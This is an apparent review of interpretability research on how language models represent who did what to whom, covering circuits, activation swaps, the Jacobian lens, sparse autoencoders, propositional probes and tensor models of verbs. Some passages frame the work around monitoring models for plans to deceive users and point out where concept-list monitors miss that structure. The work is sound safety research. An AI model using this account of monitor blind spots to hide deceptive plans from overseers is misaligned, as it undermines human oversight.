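Of these studies, only the one by Aljaafari and colleagues is explicitly about semantic roles. They gave models the beginnings of sentences and looked for the components that determine the next word. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" can be completed with "office", the goal, while "The courier delivered the package with the" can be completed with "truck", the instrument. They tested eight roles, including beneficiary, location and time, but not agent or patient. They used three Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion.

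Both nouns would come at the same place in the sentence, so order of mention can't explain the difference. But the preposition can, because a model that has learned which words tend to follow "delivered" and "with the" could choose "truck" without representing an instrument slot. Aljaafari and colleagues also tried other wordings for locations and instruments. The circuits remained about as compact and as important to the output, but this doesn't show that the model used the same components for each wording.

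The task also differs from binding in a more basic way, because the model has to supply a filler for a slot that the sentence has just opened rather than record which of two nouns already fills it.

In the largest Pythia model, circuits for different roles shared few components. If these circuits assign roles, the model seems to have a separate mechanism for each role rather than one rule for all. For the same role, that model and Llama shared about half of their most important components but only 14% of the connections between those components.

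Two other results need some caution. The finding that a few components account for about 90% of the effect seems to apply within the 200 most influential connections, the only ones the researchers kept. By the end of training, those connections involved 31 to 36 components. The researchers also report that the instrument circuit was already indispensable at step 32 of 143,000. A model can hardly have learned what an instrument is by then, so the circuit was probably doing something simpler, such as predicting common words.

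### Separating order from role

| Study | Separates its finding from order of mention? | What the model could use instead of a role |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | No | Kind of word (person or country) |
| Dai and colleagues (2024) | No, the finding is the order | Kind of word (box or object) |
| Dai and colleagues (2026) | Largely, by reordering later descriptions | The predicate ("born in" or "living in") |
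| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Between clauses, but not within one | Kind of word (person or food) |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | The variable's letter |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Yes | The preposition |

None of these experiments uses two nouns of the same kind that could swap places, as "the lawyer" and "the author" can. Such an experiment can't just repeat the edits to Alice and Bob, because when a model that reads from left to right reaches "lawyer", it can mark the lawyer as the first person mentioned but not yet as the agent. The attention head that tracked the agent in BERT didn't face this limit, because BERT reads in both directions. A left-to-right model has to record the role at the verb or later, which fits the finding that edits to slots in GPT-OSS worked much better when they covered later tokens.

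A suitable experiment would use active and passive sentences about the same two people, where each person is mentioned first in half the sentences and is the agent in half. Researchers could average the difference that the agent makes to the model's activations at the verb and every later token. They could then add this difference to the activations for a new sentence and ask the model who performed the action. If the edit reverses the answer for both active and passive sentences, order of mention can't explain the reversal.

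### How a successful swap can mislead

Even then, the swap could mislead if it changes only part of a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a swap can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that part.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is always 0 because the model gets its answer from another component. The output is (1, 0) for one sentence and (−1, 0) for the same sentence with the lawyer and the author swapped. Replacing one output with the other has no effect on the answer, since the second number is still 0.

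Now suppose a researcher swaps only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). This part is (0.5, 0.5) for the first sentence and (−0.5, −0.5) for the second. Putting the first in place of the second gives

(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the answer can change to the lawyer. This change does not show where the model stores the agent, because the swap has turned information that the model does not use into a signal that it never normally produces.

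Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a task where a model completes a sentence with one of two names. They searched for a direction that changes the answer and found one in a multi-layer perceptron that, according to earlier research, contributed almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method, since they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. One such test, suggested by the example above, is to swap all of a component's output. If that doesn't change the answer but swapping only part of the output does, the part is suspect.

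Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that everyone wants to keep, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found resulted from how they trained and tested their directions. The first point has some merit, because in the example one could also say that the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) both encode the agent and that their effects on the second number normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

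Feng and Steinhardt's test of factorizability avoids this problem because it replaced whole vectors. The swaps of digits and variable names could have it, since they changed only some directions. But the researchers chose those directions for what they predict rather than for their effect on the answer. A direction that is always 0 predicts nothing, so they were less likely to mix one in.

A related criticism concerns how freely researchers may choose what to swap. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, they map the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables, and they usually require this map to be linear. Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel proved in 2025 that without the linearity requirement, and under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map can match any network to any algorithm. On the task with two names, their maps gave perfect results even for language models with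 random weights, which can't do the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend this general approach to explaining networks, and argued in the same year that such questions are best studied together with generalization and prediction. For argument slots, researchers could fit the map on sentences about lawyers and authors, and use it to swap agents in sentences about blacksmiths. They should also try this on a network with random weights, where it ought to fail.

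## Can tools that list a model's concepts tell who did what to whom?

People who monitor a model for dangerous plans can't run a separate experiment on every sentence it processes. They need a tool that shows what the model represents as it works, preferably in ordinary words, and most of the available tools produce a list of concepts. Suppose such a list contains "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". It fits both of these statements:

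Plan(model, Deceive(model, user))

Plan(user, Deceive(user, model))

In the first, the model plans to deceive its user, and in the second the user plans to deceive the model. The list also fits two stranger cases, where one plans for the other to do the deceiving. A tool's list can therefore leave out the roles even if the model represents them.

### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. For every token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

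A small change to a vector *h* in a middle layer also changes the final-layer vectors, at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that relates the one change to the other. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix *J* for each layer. The model's own output matrix *W* then gives every token a score (leaving out a rescaling step):

scores = *W J h*

Averaging separates a general readiness to output a word from the vector's effect in one particular text. The result is a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" was prominent in the list just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

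Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. A small number of them, usually no more than 25, combine to form a part of the vector that accounts for at most 10% of the variation but largely determines what the model can report. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only this part of a concept's vector, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest of the vector did so only 5% of the time. They compare this small part to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store that many processes in the brain can read.

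The lens looks promising for safety work because words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the workspace during tests even when the model didn't write them. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient. They note that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three belong together, and they leave open whether the workspace has further structure. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, predicts that the lens will be useful, for example as a source of hypotheses about odd behavior, but limited.

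A list of words could still reveal roles if "rescuer" appeared at the token "lawyer" and "victim" at the token "author". Experiments are needed to determine whether the workspace contains anything of this kind.

### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Only the larger Gemma was a version trained to follow instructions. They used 600 groups of four sentences, built from three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four constructions. After each sentence they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. In this example, a positive number means that "doctor" was the likelier answer:

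| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

The answers are all correct, although the model was much less sure when the doctor was the patient.

The researchers then trained linear probes to read the role from the vector at the end of the sentence, or from part of it. Guessing would score 50%.

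| What the probe received | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Its projection onto 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The workspace part (16 lens directions) | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the workspace hardly affects the probe, and a probe given only the workspace does little better than guessing. The random directions are an important control, because any 16 directions out of several thousand would miss most of the information. The workspace scored lower than the random directions, but by only 1.6 percentage points in the two Gemma models. In another test on the smaller Gemma, the score for random directions varied by 1.7 points depending on which ones the researchers drew. The workspace therefore isn't especially rich in information about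 roles, but these scores don't show that it has unusually little.

Linear probes may be the wrong tool for detecting binding. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that they are insufficient, because separating every combination with a linear rule may take exponentially many dimensions. Dawlah and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe, which did no better on the workspace. However, that probe used a random sample of only 2,048 products of pairs of numbers in the vector. A vector of 5,120 numbers, as in Qwen3.6, has about 13 million such products, so the probe could easily have missed most of the ones that mattered.

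### New pairs of nouns

The probes at the end of the sentence scored only 28% with the whole vector and 32% with the workspace on a pair of nouns held out of training. Such inverted scores can occur even with perfect binding, so they aren't evidence against the workspace in particular. But they mean a monitor couldn't rely on such a probe for people it wasn't trained on.

Probes at the noun itself did transfer to new pairs, though weakly:

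| What the probe received | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 59.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| Its projection onto 16 random directions | 71.3% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| The workspace part | 52.4% | 51.4% | 51.0% |

All three models process text from left to right, so the vector at a sentence's first noun can't show that noun's role, and a probe gets one of the two sentences that begin with "The doctor" wrong. It can therefore classify at most three of the four sentences correctly in a group like the one above. These scores are better than they look, since 64% should be compared with a maximum of 75% rather than 100%.

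The workspace also does worse against random directions at the noun than at the end of the sentence. At the noun, the random directions beat it by 6 to 19 points. For Qwen3.6, they also beat the whole vector that contains them, probably because a probe with fewer inputs has less chance to fit the peculiarities of its training nouns.

### Pushing and deleting

In a second experiment, Dawlah and colleagues tried to change who the model named as the agent. For each noun, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the vector most increases the log-odds of that noun as the answer. Moving the smaller Gemma's vector in this direction raised the log-odds by 0.94, moving it in the opposite direction lowered them by 0.99, and moving it in a random direction had almost no effect.

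A push like this could make the model output "doctor" more often, whoever did the treating. To check for this, the researchers measured the gap between sentences with the doctor as agent and sentences with the doctor as patient. In the example, the averages are 8.56 and −1.69, so the gap is 10.25. Adding 1 to all four numbers changes the report but not the gap. If the push made the doctor the agent, it should raise the numbers for the patient sentences much more than those for the agent sentences, and the gap should shrink.

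It didn't. With the strongest push on the larger Gemma, the gap grew by 0.18, but it grew by 0.22 when the researchers used the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. The other models showed no effect specific to binding either.

This result deserves little weight. The researchers pooled sentences in which the doctor was the agent with sentences in which the doctor was the patient, so nothing in the method makes the direction distinguish the roles. The direction resembles the Jacobian lens direction for one noun minus the direction for the other, and it probably mainly affects which word the model outputs. The researchers also computed a direction that does compare the roles, the average agent vector minus the average patient vector, but at the end of the sentence it varied too much from sample to sample to be usable.

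The edits may also have been too weak. Dawlah and colleagues tested this by swapping the lens components of two nouns, much as Gurnee and colleagues had done with the two sports. The swap should have raised the probability of the other noun by at least 5 percentage points, but the largest rise in any model was about half a point. These edits changed one token at one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had edited every token. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that their steering result could mean either that the direction is irrelevant or that the edit was ineffective. The failed check doesn't affect the probe results, because the probes involve no editing.

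In the last experiment, they deleted the ten most active lens directions at one token and measured how much of the model's margin on the role question disappeared. From this they subtracted the loss on a control question, which asked which of the two people matched a professional cue. Here are the results for deletions at the noun:

| Model | Correct on roles, before and after | Extra loss on roles | Same, random directions |
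|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.0%, 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3%, 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.0%, 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

The effect in the larger Gemma is clear, and two other versions of the lens reproduced it. The model still answered 92% of the control questions correctly, so the edit hadn't simply erased the doctor. The edit also can't have removed only the doctor's role, because a noun that comes first in its sentence doesn't have a readable role yet. The deleted directions may have contained information the model needs at later tokens to assign the role, such as order of mention. That would explain how the workspace can matter for binding even though probes find almost no roles in it.

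Dawlah and colleagues report damage in one model of three. The negative result for Qwen3.6 is fairly convincing, since the deletion changed the vector about five times as much as a random deletion did. But the smaller Gemma lost almost as much as the larger one. The researchers set that result aside because the two questions weren't equally hard for this model. That is a good reason to call the result undecided, but not to count it as negative. The result also matters for the explanation, because the researchers can't tell whether the effect in the larger Gemma comes from its size or its instruction training, and the smaller model is neither as large nor instruction-trained.

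Deleting directions at the end of the sentence made almost no difference in any model, even when the directions were random. The necessary information was presumably still available from other tokens.

The timing of the question may have mattered too. Gurnee and colleagues found that what enters the workspace depends on what the model has to do. When they asked Claude to continue a passage that required an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the workspace. It did appear when they first asked which part of speech would come next. Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles only after the sentence, so the task didn't call for putting roles into the workspace during reading. It would be fairer to ask "Who treated someone?" before the sentence. Explicit roles might also be more useful to a model planning a deception than to one reading about a doctor, but nobody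 has tested this.

### Features for words and features for words in slots

Sparse autoencoders produce lists too, but researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. The autoencoder learns its features by rebuilding each vector from only a few of them. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million features were active at a time. After training, researchers name a feature, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, after the texts that activate it.

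Whether the list shows who saved whom depends on what the features stand for. At the full stop, three kinds of list are possible:

| Features | "The lawyer saved the author" | "The author saved the lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | lawyer, author | lawyer, author |
| Words and roles | lawyer, author, agent, patient | lawyer, author, agent, patient |
| Words in slots | lawyer-as-agent, author-as-patient | author-as-agent, lawyer-as-patient |

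Only features that each represent a word in a particular slot tell the two sentences apart. Zhang and McCoy derived an autoencoder with such features from a tensor product representation (TPR), but they had specified the slots themselves.

An ordinary autoencoder might also learn features for noun-role pairs, because its training rewards activating few features. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that one feature for a combination can rebuild a vector as well as separate features for the parts. At the token "lawyer", a single feature for lawyer-as-agent can replace one for "lawyer" and one for "agent". This would help a monitor but could mislead a researcher, since the autoencoder might list a single feature for each pair even if the model combines nouns and roles by a general rule.

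*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a network where this could happen, a small transformer trained to look up facts such as where Alice lives. Its first layer stores each answer with an address that is roughly the sum of a vector for the person and a vector for the relation. Two features, one for the person and one for the relation, would describe the address faithfully, but a single feature for "Alice's home" would make a shorter list.

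*A is for Absorption* found that a seemingly clear feature may fail to activate where it should because a more specific one activates instead. A "lawyer" feature might then activate for lawyers everywhere except in the agent slot, so a monitor that relied on it would miss lawyers who perform the action.

Even if a tool finds the right features, researchers may mislabel them. The texts that activate a lawyer-as-agent feature are all about lawyers, so a researcher could easily label it "lawyer". Only sentences with a lawyer as patient would reveal the mistake. Binding IDs, the tags that link a person to a country, would be even harder to name. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that these IDs could produce "features" with no interpretation of their own.

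Researchers can fix the meaning of some features in advance. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature for each relation and leaves at least 10,000 others unassigned. It calls the reserved features "relation slots", but they indicate which relation a question is about, not who fills that relation's argument slots.

### From concepts to propositions

The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that lists of concepts are the wrong goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. We need to know which proposition (a claim that can be true or false) the model represents, and its attitude to that proposition. For example, a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

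A longer list might include "not", which would distinguish the two cases about killing. The two cases of deception are a stronger argument for propositions, because their lists would be the same no matter how complete they were.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain move has a 0.8 probability of winning, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no beliefs or desires, the log only needs to record states that play a similar part in explaining behavior, and that even a thermostat has a goal in this sense.

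By this standard, sparse autoencoders and probes have complementary weaknesses. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but they cannot have a separate feature for every proposition. Probes can target a proposition, but someone has to choose it in advance and know whether it is true in the training examples. Probes also work better for beliefs than for goals. Chalmers suggests combining an autoencoder's concepts with a probe that determines which of them belong together.

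### Reading out whole statements

A probe of this kind already exists for a very small world. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, worked with texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favorite food. From the vectors of Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, they extracted statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) in three steps:

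1. Linear probes check each token for a name, a country, a job or a food.
2. A similarity score compares the binding IDs in the vectors for each name and each of the other words.
3. Each country, job or food goes to the person with the highest score.

To locate the IDs, the researchers erased the difference between the two people's IDs, so the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then changed the vectors for a name and a country together and looked for pairs of directions that restored the right answer. They found that 50 dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to restore it.

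They trained the probes on simple template sentences and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The score is the number of statements that appear in both the extracted list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. A list with all the right words but half of them assigned to the wrong person would score 3/9, or 0.33.

| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
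|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, after training to answer Spanish questions wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When the researchers compared the vectors in 50 random dimensions instead, the probes scored 0.29 to 0.33, as expected if they found the words but not the pairs. In the last three rows, which are the most interesting for monitoring, the model gave wrong answers, but its vectors still linked most of the facts to the right people. Stereotypes about men's and women's jobs affected the probes too, but less than they affected the model's answers.

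Many small errors don't show up in the scores. All six statements were correct for only 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations. With three people, the similarity score no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

A more basic limitation in telling who did what to whom is that the method doesn't decode the predicate. It infers LivesIn from the fact that Italy is a country, so a text in which Carol was born in Italy and lives in Japan would produce two LivesIn statements. The similarity score is also symmetric, so at best the probes could show that the lawyer and the author belong together, not which one acted on the other. Feng and colleagues leave roles to future work.

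Earlier probes did test relations between two things. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, turned candidate statements about a text-based game into sentences of the form "the *a* is *r* the *b*" and trained a probe to judge them from a model's vectors. This format puts the two objects in a definite order, but many such statements are easy to judge correctly without information about which object has which role. For example, if a key and a chest are related by "in", the key is almost certainly the object inside. Someone also has to supply every statement.

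### What each tool would need

| Tool | What it could report about the lawyer and the author | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list with "lawyer", "author" and "saved" | Role words at the right nouns, or a separate way to pair them |
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features for words, or for words in slots | Features specific to slots, and names that mention the slot |
| Role probe on the whole vector | The lawyer is the agent | Reliable transfer to new nouns, and the verb |
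| Propositional probes | The lawyer and the author belong together | A probe for the verb, and a comparison that isn't symmetric |

The propositional probes seem closest to doing this, because they already assemble statements from parts. Someone could add a probe for verbs and replace the symmetric score with two scores, one for how well a noun matches the verb's agent and one for how well it matches the patient. These scores would have to use vectors at the verb or later, because a left-to-right model can't determine the roles before it processes the verb.

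The statement about deception requires more than this because "plan" takes a whole proposition as one of its arguments, and that proposition has its own agent and patient. If a tool reports only "agent: model", we can't tell whether the model is planning, deceiving or both. The model may also form the plan without writing it down, so there might be no "user" token to check for a role.

Tools that describe a vector in free text can state who did what to whom, because an English sentence, unlike a list of concepts, has places for agents and patients. Gurnee and colleagues note that such tools can express relations the Jacobian lens can't, but that they require more resources and may invent details that aren't in the vector. Roles would be easy to invent. Given only "model", "user" and "deceive", a tool that writes fluent English would produce a sentence with a deceiver and a victim, and a reader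 couldn't tell whether the roles came from the vector or from a guess based on what usually happens. Researchers could check by swapping the two roles in the monitored text and seeing whether they also swap in the description.

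## Are predicates stored as functions that take an argument?

Most slot-and-filler codes, including the usual tensor product representation (TPR), treat a verb such as "saved" as another filler. But a predicate could also be an operation that turns the vector for "lawyer" into a different vector. Computational linguists designed models of this kind well before anyone looked for such operations in a trained language model.

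### Adjectives as matrices

Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, started from a problem with adjectives. A red Ferrari is red on the outside, a red watermelon is red on the inside, and a fake gun isn't a gun at all. Many semanticists therefore treat an adjective as a function that turns the meaning of a noun into the meaning of a phrase. Baroni and Zamparelli represented this function as a matrix *B* that multiplies the noun's vector *v*:

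phrase = *B v*

In one study, researchers made vectors for nouns and for whole phrases, such as "chair" and "green chair". They counted which words occurred near each noun or phrase in about 2.8 billion words of text, then compressed the counts to 300 numbers. For each of 36 adjectives, they fitted a matrix that turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors as closely as possible, and tested it on phrases left out of the fitting.

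The matrices predicted these phrases better than several rival methods did. One rival computed *A u* + *B v*, where *u* is the adjective's vector, *v* is the noun's vector, and the matrices *A* and *B* are the same for all adjectives. This is the form of a linearly transformed TPR, with one matrix per slot, so the comparison tests treating an adjective as an operation against treating it as a filler. However, the more accurate method also had many more parameters, with 90,000 for each adjective, while the rival's two matrices had 180,000 for all 36 adjectives together.

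Baroni and Zamparelli called their own model "too syntax-sensitive". It would need one matrix for "green" in "green chair" and another for "green" in "the chair is green", and nothing in the model would connect the two.

### A verb that takes two arguments

A matrix has room for only one argument. For transitive verbs, Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, used a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with one dimension for the subject, one for the object and one for the resulting sentence. They based it on a grammar in which "likes" has the type *n*ʳ *s n*ˡ, meaning that it needs a noun on its left and a noun on its right to make a sentence, *s*. In "John likes Mary", each noun cancels the matching part of the verb's type:

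*n* (*n*ʳ *s n*ˡ) *n* → *s*

Each cancellation in the grammar corresponds to an inner product between vectors, so every slot of the verb is a dimension of its tensor.

For a small example, let the lawyer be (1, 0) and the author (0, 1), as before. A true sentence gets the vector (1, 0) and a false one (0, 1). If the lawyer saved the author and nobody else saved anyone, the tensor for "saved" has these eight numbers:

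| Object | Part of the result | Subject: lawyer | Subject: author |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | true | 0 | 0 |
| lawyer | false | 1 | 1 |
| author | true | 1 | 0 |
| author | false | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the verb takes its object first. We multiply the upper half of the table by the first number in the object's vector and the lower half by the second, then add the halves. For the author, (0, 1), only the lower half remains. It is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it represents "saved the author", which still needs a subject. Multiplying it by the lawyer's vector gives

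true: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

false: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

The result is (1, 0), so the sentence is true. In the reversed sentence, "saved the lawyer" is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the author's vector gives (0, 1), so that sentence is false.

We could also have put in the subject first, which gives a matrix for "the lawyer saved". Putting in the object then gives the same final answer, so one tensor allows several of the decompositions that Frege described.

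The tensor also gives a result for fillers that nobody considered when choosing its numbers. If the judge is (0.8, 0.2), "The judge saved the author" comes out as (0.8, 0.2), or mostly true, because the judge resembles the lawyer. This is wrong as a record of what happened, but it could be a sensible estimate of how plausible the sentence is. Coecke and colleagues left practical applications to later work. *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations* (Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette, 2011) built vectors of this kind from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text, and used them in two experiments on ambiguous words.

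Unlike a TPR, the result may not contain the arguments. "The author saved the lawyer" and "The lawyer saved the lawyer" both give (0, 1), so the arguments can't be recovered from it. A longer sentence vector could preserve them, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Zhang and McCoy's probes could recover the subject and object from a single vector, so language models do preserve the arguments. A model that applies verbs as functions must therefore also store their arguments.

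Size is another difficulty. If nouns and sentences are each represented by 300 numbers, each transitive verb needs 27 million. With 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, each verb would need about 453 million, more than three times the model's total parameter count. A transformer can't store an unrestricted tensor for every verb. At most, it could use heavily compressed tensors or a procedure that many verbs share.

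### Relations as matrices in a trained model

In trained models, researchers have mostly looked for such operations in the recall of facts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" when it completes "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the vector at the end of the name in a middle layer, and *o* the final-layer vector that determines the next word. The model's computation from *s* to *o* is complicated, but Hernandez and colleagues approximated it with a formula they call a linear relational embedding:

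*o* = *Ws* + *b*

The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every musician. To find them, Hernandez and colleagues used the same idea as a tangent to a curve. At *x* = 3, the curve *x*² has a slope of 6, and its tangent is 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 3.1 the tangent gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at *x* = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. For vectors, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope, and the Jacobian lens uses it too. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians and the constants over eight examples of a relation. They also multiplied *W* by a number above 1, because the averages underestimated how much the output changes.

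The formula can work for new musicians only if the model's computation is nearly linear across all of them. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues measured how often the formula's most likely next word matched the model's, a rate they call faithfulness. They tried 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, and counted only facts that GPT-J got right. In 48% of the relations, the formula agreed with the model for most subjects.

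Linear methods failed badly on other relations. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method tested reached more than 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

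They also used the formula to change the model's answers. By inverting *W*, they calculated how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the answer would become "guitar", and then made that change in the model. Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.84) and was usually higher than faithfulness. The formula therefore captures something the model uses, at least for the relations it fits.

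Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the formula to find directions in the subjects' vectors. From "France" and the relation "is located in the country of", they calculated a direction that should be strong in the vector for "Paris" and weak in the vector for "Tokyo". This direction represents "ξ is located in France", a predicate with one of its two slots filled, like the matrix for "saved the author".

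In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, these directions identified the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary linear classifier. Editing the model with them made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the classifier. All the directions for a relation come from the same matrix, so their success is some evidence that "located in France" and "located in China" share structure in the model. Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, because they have no second subject on which to test a direction.

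### Is the relation in the matrix?

If the matrix *W* represented the relation, using the matrix for "largest city" in the formula for "capital" should produce largest cities. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tried this on OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and 24 athletes. The table shows how often the formula gave the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant *b*:

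| Relation that supplied *b* | With its own *W* | With the other relation's *W* | Without *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Position played | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Sport played | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The answers mostly followed the constant. The matrix seems to bring out what the model associates with a country or an athlete, while the constant determines which of these the model reports. This reverses Baroni and Zamparelli's design, because here the part specific to the predicate is an added vector.

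In another experiment, Rohweder and colleagues estimated a matrix from prompts of the form "France is known for", which don't mention the relation under study, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Across 28 relations, these ranks correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own formula. The formula was 87.5% faithful for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. This also suggests that a relation may look linear mainly because the vector for the subject already makes the answer prominent. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Merullo and colleagues that the formulas are more faithful when subject and answer often occur together in the training text.

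The swaps have an important limitation, however. Positions and sports are different words, and the researchers chose countries whose capital and largest city differ. The constant could therefore do its job simply by favoring capitals over other cities. The two slots of "saved" accept the same people, so that trick won't work. Consider two short texts:

| Text | Who saved the author? | Whom did the author save? |
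|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author, and the author saved the judge. | lawyer | judge |
| The judge saved the author, and the author saved the lawyer. | judge | lawyer |

A linear formula that answers both questions from the author's vector would need a different matrix for each. If only the constants differed, going from "who" to "whom" would change the judge's score relative to the lawyer's by the same amount in both texts. But this change must favor the judge in the first text and the lawyer in the second.

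The Jacobian method may also miss relations that are linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, using a vector taken before the model processed the question. The questions were about tense, truth, language and subjectivity. For tense and truth, the probes matched the answers of both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with scores of 0.9 or higher, where 1 is perfect. Linear relational embeddings came close to these scores only for truth.

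So Hernandez and colleagues may have underestimated how many relations are linear. But the probes chose among two to 20 possible answers, which is much easier than naming a CEO from the model's whole vocabulary. The score also depended on how the question was worded. In Gemma 2, it fell by about 12.5 points when the question about a sentence's language was written in Spanish or Italian instead of English or Chinese.

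### A vector that sets off an operation

To complete the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a language model has to infer that the task is to give the opposite of each word. In 2023, two research teams found that a single vector can convey such a task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models some examples of a task, followed by an arbitrary word and an arrow. They copied the vector at that last arrow from a middle layer, then inserted it at the arrow after a different word in a prompt with no examples. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their usual accuracy with the vector, compared with 10 to 20% without it. The definition of a task vector in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires it to encode the task without information about the new input.

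Hendel and colleagues also put a task vector into prompts whose examples showed a different task. For three pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task in 77 to 95% of cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "down", and then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts. If the right answer became more likely, that head helped convey the task. They added up the average outputs of the ten most important of GPT-J's 448 heads to get a function vector for each task.

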